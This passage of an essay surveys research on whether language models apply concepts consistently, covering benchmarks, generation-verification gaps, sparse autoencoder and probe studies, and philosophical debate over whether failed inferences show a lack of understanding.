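The models were worst at recognising psychological biases and best at writing examples of them. If they simply lacked some of the concepts they had defined, we would expect them to do badly on every task in the same domain. For the recognition task, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as the right answer. It can be debatable whether an anxious post is an example of "catastrophizing", but a model that agreed with the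 outvoted psychologist was marked wrong.

Game theory shows the opposite pattern, possibly because its prompts added extra conditions. One prompt asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in this domain, but a person who understood Pareto optimality could also fail without scratch paper. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing figure mostly reflects results on payoff tables.

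The study did not give the test to people. Mancoridis and colleagues describe mistakes they think no competent person would make, and offering a rhyme that doesn't rhyme is a convincing example. But students do memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition is a better keystone for "haiku" than for "mixed strategy Nash equilibrium". The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. This result addresses the complaint that defining a concept is too easy, but a model would still make mistakes on debatable posts however many clear cases it had classified first.

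The benchmark does show that these models sometimes defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. Its figures are a poor guide to how often current models do so, because the ones tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. The nearest later evidence comes from a simulated market in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026). GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the condition, but carried it out only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini carried it out in 7% to 26% of cases. In its best condition, it described the strategy as often as it carried it out, which the paper treats as closing the gap. But in 15% of cases there, it described the right strategy and played a wrong one, so equal totals don't mean that its descriptions and actions matched in each case.

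### When models judge their own examples

A model might misapply "haiku" because it has a settled but mistaken idea of a haiku, or because it has no settled idea. To separate these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a new conversation, they then showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of verdicts that contradicted what the model had meant to write, again doubled so that chance is 1.

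| Model | Incoherence score | Share of contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | about 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | about 10% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | about 6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | about 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | about 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | about 2% |

The two lowest scores belong to models trained to reason before answering, which suggests that written reasoning helps. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than o1-mini, another reasoning model, so reasoning is not the whole explanation.

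Coherent models were not necessarily accurate. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rates on both kinds of task and one of the highest incoherence scores. The paper attributes potemkins partly to a model's conflicting ideas of the same concept, but that can't explain most of DeepSeek-R1's failures.

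A contradiction doesn't show which of the two answers was wrong. GPT-4o was right that its rhyme didn't rhyme, so some of its incoherence may come from judging examples better than it writes them. A very high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is guessing. Claude scored 1.04 for game theory, and a model that gave the same verdict on every example would score 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to invent related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The average score was 0.62, which means about 31% of grades were not the expected ones. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkins because a model may also wrongly approve a bad answer.

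That description holds only if every unexpected grade shows a misunderstanding of the concept. Each model also had to grade a version of its answer into which it had inserted a subtle error, and missing the error counted against it too. This may be why o3-mini scored 0.66 here and only 0.03 on the simpler test. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) develops a related measure of how often a model invokes a concept the same way when generating and evaluating.

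### Mostly a test of grounds

All these tasks concern the conditions under which a concept applies. Classifying is the most direct test, since the model has to decide whether a poem's features justify calling it a haiku. Editing tests whether the model can identify which features determine whether a poem is a haiku. Generating starts from the word, because a model asked for a haiku must infer that the middle line needs seven syllables. This is a consequence of calling a poem a haiku, but it only repeats part of the definition.

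To test for harmony, we also need to know what the model infers once it has applied the word. If someone's decision is an example of the sunk cost fallacy, it follows that they are giving weight to money they can't get back, and that this is a poor reason to continue. It doesn't follow that they should give up, because there may be other good reasons to go on. A model could classify every example correctly and still infer that they should give up, and none of the benchmark's three tasks would detect this.

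The incoherence test doesn't fill this gap, because it compares two ways of applying the same grounds. A model that always counted Germans as "Boche", both when giving examples and when judging them, would score a perfect 0 whether or not it also inferred that Germans are cruel.

### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

Stories come closer to testing consequences. A reader who learns that Mary is a vegetarian expects her not to order a cheeseburger. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on how people read. The stories in each pair differed only in a passage near the beginning, which conflicted with a later sentence in one version but not in the other. Fifteen conflicts were between a character's traits and behaviour, as with Mary. Ten were between an event and its setting,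 such as a man putting on old jeans for dinner at a formal restaurant.

The models' probabilities reflected the conflict. All six found the later sentence less likely when it clashed with the earlier passage. Choosing the version with the less likely sentence as the incoherent one gave the right answer 69% to 88% of the time. A probe trained on the models' internal activity at the end of that sentence did about as well or better. (The next section discusses what probes can show.)

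The models' stated judgements were much less sensitive. On a seven-point scale of coherence, Llama 3.1 70B gave the consistent stories an average of 6.5 and the inconsistent ones 4.6, the largest difference. Qwen2.5 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61. Reasoning models were not reliably better, and sometimes flagged innocent details as odd. Qwen3 8B, for example, flagged a character exercising before and after his walks.

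So these models drew the consequence in the probability sense, but often didn't use it when judging the story. The task may explain part of the difference, because the probabilities were measured at the conflicting sentence, while the ratings came at the end and covered the whole story. A more direct question, such as whether Mary's order fits what we know about her, might have produced better answers.

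De Langis and colleagues also report that models were more sensitive to conflicts with a setting than to conflicts with a trait, and suggest that models rely more on general knowledge than on what the story says about a character. The evidence from probabilities is weak. In the original stories, a conflict with a trait multiplied perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, by about 1.8 on average, and a conflict with a setting multiplied it by about 1.9. The absolute increase was larger for settings mainly because those sentences were already more surprising in the consistent versions. Probes detected conflicts with a setting more accurately, but with so few stories this is only suggestive.

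The study covers only one half of a harmony test, since the models never had to decide whether Mary was a vegetarian. The passage that establishes a trait may also describe the character's habits, and the cheeseburger could be surprising because of those habits rather than the word "vegetarian". A researcher could isolate the word's effect by comparing two versions that describe the same habits and differ only in whether they include the word.

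### Speaking and judging

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared 14 models as speakers, who produce an answer, and as judges, who decide whether an answer is appropriate. They used three tasks, though only three of the models took part in the one on false assumptions:

- False assumptions: a question such as "How old is the current king of France?" takes for granted that there is a king. The speaker should challenge the assumption, and the judge should notice whether an answer does so.
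- Choice of words: German speakers, like English speakers, say "the sun" rather than "a sun" because there is only one. The speaker picks a word to fill a gap, and the judge decides whether a completed sentence is appropriate.
- Deduction: the speaker supplies a missing colour so that a conclusion follows from some premises, and the judge decides whether a given conclusion follows.

Many models judged answers better than they answered themselves. On one set of false assumptions, Mistral 7B challenged only 2% when answering but judged more than 30% of the answers correctly. Qwen3 14B was 56 points more accurate at judging the choice of words than at choosing them.

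The strongest models didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word, but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. GPT-5 was perfect in both roles on deduction. Claude's very low score as a judge of deduction is an artefact, because the scoring program could read only 5% of its verdicts.

Sieker and Zarrieß then tested whether models that judged an item correctly also produced a correct response to it. For deduction, they often did. GPT-4o supplied a valid colour for 92% of the items it judged correctly and 14% of those it misjudged. For word choice, the relationship was usually absent or reversed. GPT-4o picked the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and for all of those it misjudged.

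On one set of false assumptions, GPT-4o's two roles seemed almost perfectly linked, with success rates as a speaker of 97% and 3%. This may have a trivial explanation. If GPT-4o was judging its own answers and always said that the answer challenged the assumption, its verdict would be right exactly when its answer was correct. The same pattern would then appear even if GPT-4o had no ability to judge.

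The word-choice task is the most useful one for testing harmony because it measures the grounds for "the" in two ways. The results for GPT-5 and Claude show that a model can use a word flawlessly and still misjudge other uses of it. This is a reason to measure grounds and consequences in the same way.

### Judging definitions

The models in Mancoridis and colleagues' study were good at writing definitions, but newer models did surprisingly badly at judging definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each, either by removing an important phrase or by replacing key words with related but wrong ones. They tested five models, one of them both with and without reasoning.

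| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Faulty definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% |

The high rates in the right-hand column mostly reflect a tendency to reject everything. Averaged across the two columns, the models score between 56% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient and often accepted a faulty definition after noticing what was wrong with it.

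The prompt may have caused many of the rejections. As printed in the paper, it contains the question "Is this technical definition correct?" and the definition, but not the term. The definition of "hyperparameter", for example, describes a variable that determines how a neural network is built and trained. A reader can hardly judge whether that is correct without knowing the term. Strictness also contributed. The researchers read a sample of GPT-5.2's mistaken rejections with reasoning on and found its criticism accurate in 62% of them. For every other model, they judged the criticism unsound at least 86% of the time.

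Some errors occurred when a model used prior knowledge to fill a gap in a faulty definition. Standby redundancy is the use of spare parts that stay idle until a main part fails. The faulty version left out the main part, but GPT-5.2 put it back without comment when it paraphrased the definition, then accepted the definition as correct. Ejaz and colleagues did not test whether the models could apply the terms, but their results weaken the case for treating a definition as a model's keystone, since a model that writes good definitions may not recognise one.

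### Why recognising is usually easier than producing

The generation-verification gap is researchers' term for the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them. Early reports described models as better at producing them. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* covers a study presented in 2024, in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about AI-generated text or images. Later work more often finds that models verify better than they generate.

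Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between recognising an answer and producing one. The gap can be computational, because finding a solution can take more work than checking it; aesthetic, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it; or factual, as when someone recognises a name but can't recall it. Several of Mancoridis and colleagues' tasks have a computational gap. For example, checking a payoff table is easier than designing one, which fits the models' game theory error rates of 21% for checking and 71% for designing.

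Davidson and colleagues traced the factual gap to training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. At regular intervals they asked each model to state the fact, to confirm it and to reject a false alternative. They found three effects:

1. Models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. With enough further training, the gap usually closed.
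2. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to state the old ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.
3. When training replaced a fact with a new version, models stated only the new one but went on confirming both.

The first effect likely arises because verifying a fact only requires choosing between "yes" and "no", whereas stating it requires picking the right words from the whole vocabulary. The third probably arises because the new training text contains no statement that the old fact is false.

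The same pattern appeared in much stronger models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. These figures overstate the difference between stating and verifying, because guessing would get half of the yes/no questions right. On the doubled scale that Mancoridis and colleagues used, the failure rates would still be 0.32 for verifying and 0.50 for stating. More reasoning didn't noticeably improve the model's accuracy when stating scores. For share prices, which people write about far more often, the gap between stating and verifying had largely closed.

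Davidson and colleagues studied isolated facts, so their results may not carry over to concepts. If the third effect does, it would matter for harmony, because a model could learn a new inference from a concept without giving up the one it replaced. For example, a model trained first on texts that call whales fish, and then on newer texts that call them mammals, might say "mammal" when asked what a whale is and still answer "yes" when asked if it is a fish.

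### Training the two to agree

If a model recognises good answers better than it produces them, its verdicts could be used to improve what it produces. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, explain why the model should not be trained to make each answer's probability match its verdict on that answer. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so the verdict on each should be "yes". But a model asked for an example of a noble gas should be more likely to name helium, because people rarely mention oganesson.

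Their solution starts from an idealised speaker who never gives an answer that they believe is wrong. When asked for a wrong answer, this speaker never gives one that they believe is right. Let V be the probability that the speaker considers an answer correct, G the probability of giving it when asked for a correct answer, and W the probability of giving it when asked for a wrong one. Then:

G = V × (the chance of choosing it, if they believe it is right)

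W = (1 − V) × (the chance of choosing it, if they believe it is wrong)

If a word's popularity is the same in both cases, the two chances are equal, and dividing gives:

V / (1 − V) = G / W

In an invented example, a model gives "helium" a probability of 0.40 when asked for a noble gas and 0.004 when asked for something that isn't one. For "oganesson", the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001. Taking the ratio of the two probabilities corrects for helium's greater popularity. The ratio is 100 for both elements, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.99 for a "yes" verdict.

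Rodriguez and colleagues trained models so that a corrected score of this kind would rank pairs of answers in the same order as the models' verdicts. They also trained on some answers labelled as correct or incorrect. One task asked for examples of everyday categories, so it tested the grounds for applying ordinary words. Gemma 2 9B ranked a correct example above an incorrect one 81% of the time before training and about 92% afterwards. The correlation between its scores and its verdicts rose from 0.48 to about 0.73.

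Not all of this improvement came from agreement. Training on labelled answers alone raised the ranking to 88%, and an earlier method that didn't correct for popularity during training reached almost 92%. Correcting for popularity made a bigger difference in following instructions and writing code. The researchers don't show that the model's single most likely answer improved.

This training makes the model's examples of birds consistent with its judgments about birds, but both concern what counts as a bird. The method doesn't address what the model infers once it has called something a bird, so the concept's grounds and consequences could be as far out of harmony as before.

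Developers could use a similar method to train models for harmony directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures become visible only when we compare a model's answers to different inputs, and that developers should train for consistency between those answers. Training for harmony in this way would reduce the label effect.

Agreement between the two probabilities would not be enough, however, because training could produce it by changing either one. In the invented example of the vegan cake, the probability of "low in calories" was 0.15 after the grounds and 0.35 once the word "vegan" appeared. Training could lower the second figure to 0.15, which would remove the unsupported inference, or raise the first to 0.35, which would lead the model to make the same inference about any cake without animal ingredients. With "Boche", raising the first probability would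 turn a model that was misled by the word into one that believed Germans were cruel even without it.

Rodriguez and colleagues avoid a version of this problem by choosing tasks where the model's verdicts are more accurate than its answers, and by using labels to check the direction of training. For the choice between "the" and "a", GPT-5's usage was perfect and its verdicts were less accurate, so training it to follow them would have made its usage worse. To train for harmony, developers would likewise need evidence from outside the model about whether the grounds support the conclusion.

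## Can a mismatch between grounds and consequences be seen inside a model?

The label effect can show that "vegan" leads a model to predict fewer calories, but not what inside the model produces that prediction. A model might handle a concept's grounds and consequences separately, just as the models Coda-Forno and colleagues examined seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. With open models, researchers can look for such a split directly by recording internal activity, changing part of it and seeing how the output changes.

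### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which every layer updates. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because models represent more things than the list has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to break the list into more meaningful parts, called features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe it with two equations:

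a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the list of numbers at one layer. The first equation, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list a, with one entry for each feature. The function σ sets weak entries to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The second equation, the decoder, combines those few into x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the numbers in W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec to bring x̂ close to x.

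Each feature therefore has a direction that it reads and a direction that it writes. Suppose x is (2, 1), a feature reads the direction (1, 1), and its entry in b_enc is −2. Its activity is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 2 = 1. If it writes the direction (0, 3), it contributes 1 × (0, 3) to x̂. If x were (1, 0.5), the sum would be −0.5, σ would set it to zero, and the feature would contribute nothing. The model normally runs without the autoencoder. To test a feature, researchers change its activity, decode the result and put the decoded vector into the model in place of x.

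The encoder resembles a concept's grounds because it determines when a feature is active, and the decoder resembles the consequences because it determines what the feature adds to the activity that later layers use. This is only an analogy, and none of the studies below makes it. A feature is not a concept, since "vegan" may involve many features and one feature may respond to a single spelling of a word. A feature's effects also need not be inferences. For example, a feature that makes "school" likely after "primary" reflects a common phrase, not an inference from being primary.

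### Features that miss some of their grounds

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's examples and measured how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitation by the language model doesn't explain these failures, because people judged 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

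One known cause of such gaps is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. A "bird" feature might similarly stay inactive for penguins, even in a model that treats penguins as birds. A researcher who looked only at that feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't apply "bird" to penguins. Making the autoencoder larger doesn't solve the problem. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as the number of features rose.

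### Features that respond and features that steer

Arad and colleagues asked whether the features that respond to a word are also the ones that make a model produce it. They first passed each feature's writing direction straight through the model's final step, a shortcut called the logit lens, and noted the 20 tokens it favoured most. They then gave the feature two scores:

- Input score: the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are among those 20.
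- Output score: the increase in (1 − r/V) × p when the researchers turn the feature up strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Here p is the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

In two Gemma 2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. One feature that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it enough, the model just repeated "school". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

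This division of labour is not a lack of harmony, because a feature that makes "hair" the next word has to be active before "hair" appears, so we should expect other tokens to activate it. But it means that a researcher who finds a "vegan" feature from the texts that activate it may have the wrong feature for studying what the model infers from "vegan".

Choosing features by output score also improves steering, the practice of changing a model's internal activity to push its output towards a concept. On a steering benchmark called AxBench, features with output scores of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another. When Arad and colleagues tested all the features, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so selection alone raised the scores by about 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the 0.191 and 0.140 that the benchmark's creators had reported.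 Asking for the concept in the prompt still did much better, at about 1.07.

Features can look alike and still have different effects on the same prompt. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to be about green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second feature had strong connections to later features for the colour codes that programmers use. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model give the code for blue. Testing the feature only on the grass question would have missed this consequence.

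Goel and colleagues also tested whether such connections help predict a feature's effects. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, its score improved from 0.446 to 0.355 when it could also see which later features each candidate was connected to. The test used only ten groups, and even the better score is closer to guessing than to perfect.

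### Reading both sides from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate both sides of a feature from the model's weights, without running any text through it. They compare the feature's reading direction with each token's embedding to find the tokens that should activate it, and apply the logit lens to its writing direction to find the tokens it should promote.

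In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers read a coherent group of tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Almost no features write a coherent group at the start, but more than half do at the last layer. In Gemma 2, reading and writing coherent groups are both common in the early and late layers. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma using the same numbers to take in a token and to predict it, while Llama uses separate ones. So whether what a feature reads matches what it writes can depend on the model's architecture rather than on any concept.

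Liu and Deng set features to zero in the running model, and the results supported the predictions. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature with a coherent group of tokens changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did. But "coherent" mainly means that the tokens have similar spellings and representations in the model. One feature promotes both "trusted" and "distrust", which have opposite consequences. The method can show that this feature is about trust, but not what the model would infer about someone described as trusted.

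Some features mainly affect attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Removing a feature that determines what kind of token a position attends to typically changed the targeted attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. A feature that promotes no particular word may therefore still contribute to an inference, perhaps by directing the model's attention to a premise.

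### Effects that change with the context

If a feature's effects were like the fixed consequences of a word, removing the feature should change the output in the same way each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of autoencoder (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026). They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed.

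Among the features involved in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data to analyse. Only 25 of them pushed the scores in a single consistent direction. About 19% had effects that varied in a limited number of ways, and most of the others showed no simple pattern. Among 239 features that were active in nearly every example of tasks such as copying, translating and completing invented rules, only three had a consistent direction.

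In the rule task, the model saw examples containing sentences such as "Every storpist is a stopin" and later had to complete "Every storpist is a". With one kind of autoencoder, removing 20 features reduced accuracy from 100% to 17.9%, while removing 20 other, comparable features reduced it to 92.1% on average. With another kind, removing 78 features reduced it only to 71.3%. The features clearly mattered, but the model could complete the sentence by copying, without applying the rule to anyone.

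A feature that helped a model apply rules should have different effects in different contexts. The conclusion we can draw by the elimination rule for "if" depends on the conditional, so the feature should promote "stopin" in one prompt and a different word in another. To judge whether its effects are harmonious, we have to compare each effect with what follows in that context, not with the feature's effects elsewhere.

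### Do truth probes respect "not", "and" and "or"?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Many researchers use probes to look for a "truth direction", with true sentences at one end and false ones at the other. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", then tested them on negative versions. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, and counted anything above 0.5, the score for guessing, as a success.

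| Model | Topics, out of six, on which the probes succeeded with "not" |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, both versions | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-trained version | 6 |

A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false negations above true ones. This could happen if the probe had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, because "Krasnodar is not in Russia" would then look true. The trend suggests that more capable models take more account of "not" when they represent truth. But the threshold is low, since a probe that scored 0.51 would pass.

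Probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B's representations of simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" on every topic. They did better with "and" on three of the six topics, which Bao and colleagues suggest may be because "or" is harder for the model to interpret. However, the measure can't show whether the model distinguishes the two words. A probe that ignored the connective and just counted true parts would still get a perfect score on each type of statement, because a true "and" statement has two true parts and a false one has fewer, while a true "or" statement has at least one and a false one has none. A better test would join one true and one false sentence with each word, and check that the probe rates only the "or" version as true.

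Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. De Langis and colleagues' probes detected the conflict between Mary's vegetarianism and her cheeseburger, although the models' ratings of the story barely reflected it. Bao and colleagues did not test whether models use the truth direction. They note that Marks and Tegmark found strong effects in 2023 when they changed models' activity along one such direction, but also that probes often pick up features that only correlate with the one researchers want.

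### Attention heads for deduction

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) tested directly which parts of a model cause its deductive steps. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Five models solved problems with rules such as "if A and B, then C", writing out each step. The models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule.

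For each decision, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a fact or a rule, so that the right choice might be A in the original and F in the altered version. They then copied a head's activity from the original run into the altered run. If D is the model's preference for A over F, the head's sufficiency is:

(D after copying − D in the altered run) / (D in the original run − D in the altered run)

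Suppose D is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 1 after copying. The sufficiency is 3/6, so copying the head reverses half of the drop in D. Copying about 3% of all heads together reversed nearly all of the drop when the model was choosing a premise or a rule, and about 60% to 85% when it was deciding whether to add another premise. The heads that picked up facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and copying a few of them usually did much less. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads carry the same information.

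Removing about 3% of the heads reduced the share of correct steps to nearly zero on the researchers' own problems, while removing random heads did much less harm. The accuracy of phi-4, one of the models, fell to 35% and 41% on two standard tests of deduction. The models often kept to the right format but reasoned incorrectly. Scores on a test of general knowledge also fell, but by less, and in one example the model could no longer use the information in the problem. The heads are therefore important for deduction, but not only for deduction. Some of the damage may also have come from the method, because setting a head's output to zero can put a model into a state that never normally occurs.

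These problems use only the elimination rule for "if", never the introduction rule. The three decisions also concern which permitted step to take, and Grok 4.3 failed at that choice in the problem about Bob. To compare the two rules, researchers could remove the same heads while a model proves "if A, then C" by assuming A and deriving C through a chain of rules. The chain also uses elimination, so they would have to check separately whether the model can still make the assumption and later drop it. The two rules could be in harmony even if they depended on different heads, because separate mechanisms can follow matching rules.

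### An experiment that joins the two halves

None of these studies follows an ordinary concept from its grounds to its consequences, but researchers could do so by combining their methods. They would need an open model with a sparse autoencoder, and a word with a label effect, such as "vegan" in the earlier test. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Find features that are active after descriptions of cakes without animal ingredients, and inactive after similar descriptions that include one. The word "vegan" must not appear. Because single features can miss some of their grounds, use several phrasings and collect a group of features.
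2. Suppress the group and check that "vegan" becomes a less probable completion. If it doesn't, the features may respond to ingredients without helping the model to infer the concept.
3. Suppress the same group and measure the probability of each consequence.
4. Add "so the cake is vegan" to the prompt, find the features that become active only then, and suppress those instead.
5. Repeat the measurements with random features of similar activity, and with unrelated questions, such as whether the cake is round.

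The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Prompt | Features suppressed | "Vegan" | Contains no butter | Low in calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ground alone | none | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| ground alone | those active on the ground | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| ground and "vegan" | none | – | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| ground and "vegan" | those active only after the word | – | 0.96 | 0.17 |

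In this example, the features that lead the model to the word "vegan" also support "contains no butter". "Low in calories" depends on other features, which become active only after the word appears. Suppressing those other features reduces the label effect from 0.20 to 0.02, so the researchers would have found where most of the mismatch arises.

Suppose instead that suppressing the first group made "vegan" less likely but left "contains no butter" at 0.96. The model might then be inferring the absence of butter directly from the ingredients, which is a valid inference. To test whether the concept also has this consequence, the researchers could activate the same features in a prompt about an unspecified cake and see whether "contains no butter" becomes more likely.

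They could also check whether the model infers the concept before any text names it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a tool for translating activity in a model's middle layers into words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. If "vegan" appeared in the lens's output when the prompt listed only ingredients, that would be further evidence that the model had inferred the concept.

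### What present tools can settle

A positive result from this experiment would be more informative than a negative one. If suppressing a few features makes the model less likely to answer "low in calories" and leaves unrelated answers alone, those features help to cause the inference in the prompts tested. If nothing changes, other features may have compensated, or the autoencoder may have failed to capture the relevant activity. The experiment also could not show that a concept has no other unsupported consequences, because that would require a full account of how the model uses the concept.

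Researchers are not close to such an account. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Researchers have made more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text, but these are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

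The proposed experiment doesn't depend on the more ambitious programme, since its aim is only to find what causes one unsupported inference. Tracing particular unwanted behaviours to their causes is among the team's current priorities. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability could go from a list of ingredients to a claim about calories without writing "vegan", and its text alone would not show whether the concept had influenced the claim.

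## Does a lack of harmony show that a model lacks the concept?

A model that infers from "vegan" that a cake is low in calories may still know what "vegan" means. To conclude that it doesn't, we have to assume that anyone who has a concept makes the right inferences with it. Williamson, whose account of "Boche" came up earlier, has argued that this assumption is false even for the simplest logical words.

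### Experts who reject basic inferences

Modus ponens, the elimination rule for "if", seems as good a candidate as any for an inference that everyone who understands the word must accept. But in 1985 the American logician Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample. Shortly before the US presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Consider this argument:

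1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Anyone who had seen the polls had good reason to believe lines 1 and 2. They had no good reason to believe line 3, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win. Most logicians still accept modus ponens and look for the fault elsewhere. But McGee is an expert on conditionals, and Williamson points out that it would be absurd to say he doesn't understand "if".

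In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson makes the same point by imagining two native speakers who don't accept "every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that foxes don't exist, so he thinks the sentence is false. Stephen thinks that some animals in the evolution of foxes were borderline vixens, and that statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false, so he declines to call the sentence true. Both men use "every" and "vixen" normally in conversation, and we would treat our disagreement with them as one about foxes or logic rather than a sign that they need to learn English. Williamson concludes that understanding a word requires no particular inference, because agreement on many other points can make up for a strange view on one.

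Inferentialists have several replies. One is to require only simpler inferences than the one in McGee's example, which has one conditional inside another. McGee does not dispute simpler cases, such as inferring that the streets will flood from "if it rains, the streets flood" and "it will rain". Boghossian, who defends the link between understanding and inference, relies on cases where refusing the inference seems unintelligible, such as that of someone who says "A and B" but sees no reason to infer A.

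Another reply is that people like Peter still have the normal disposition to accept the sentence, but their theories override it. Williamson answers that Peter and Stephen could train themselves out of that disposition, and that losing it would not make them forget what "every" means.

Brandom's version of inferentialism avoids the problem by treating the rules as norms. Someone who says "if" is bound by the rules for the word, whether or not they follow them. But on this view, a bad inference shows that a speaker has broken a rule, and only someone who has the concept is bound by the rule.

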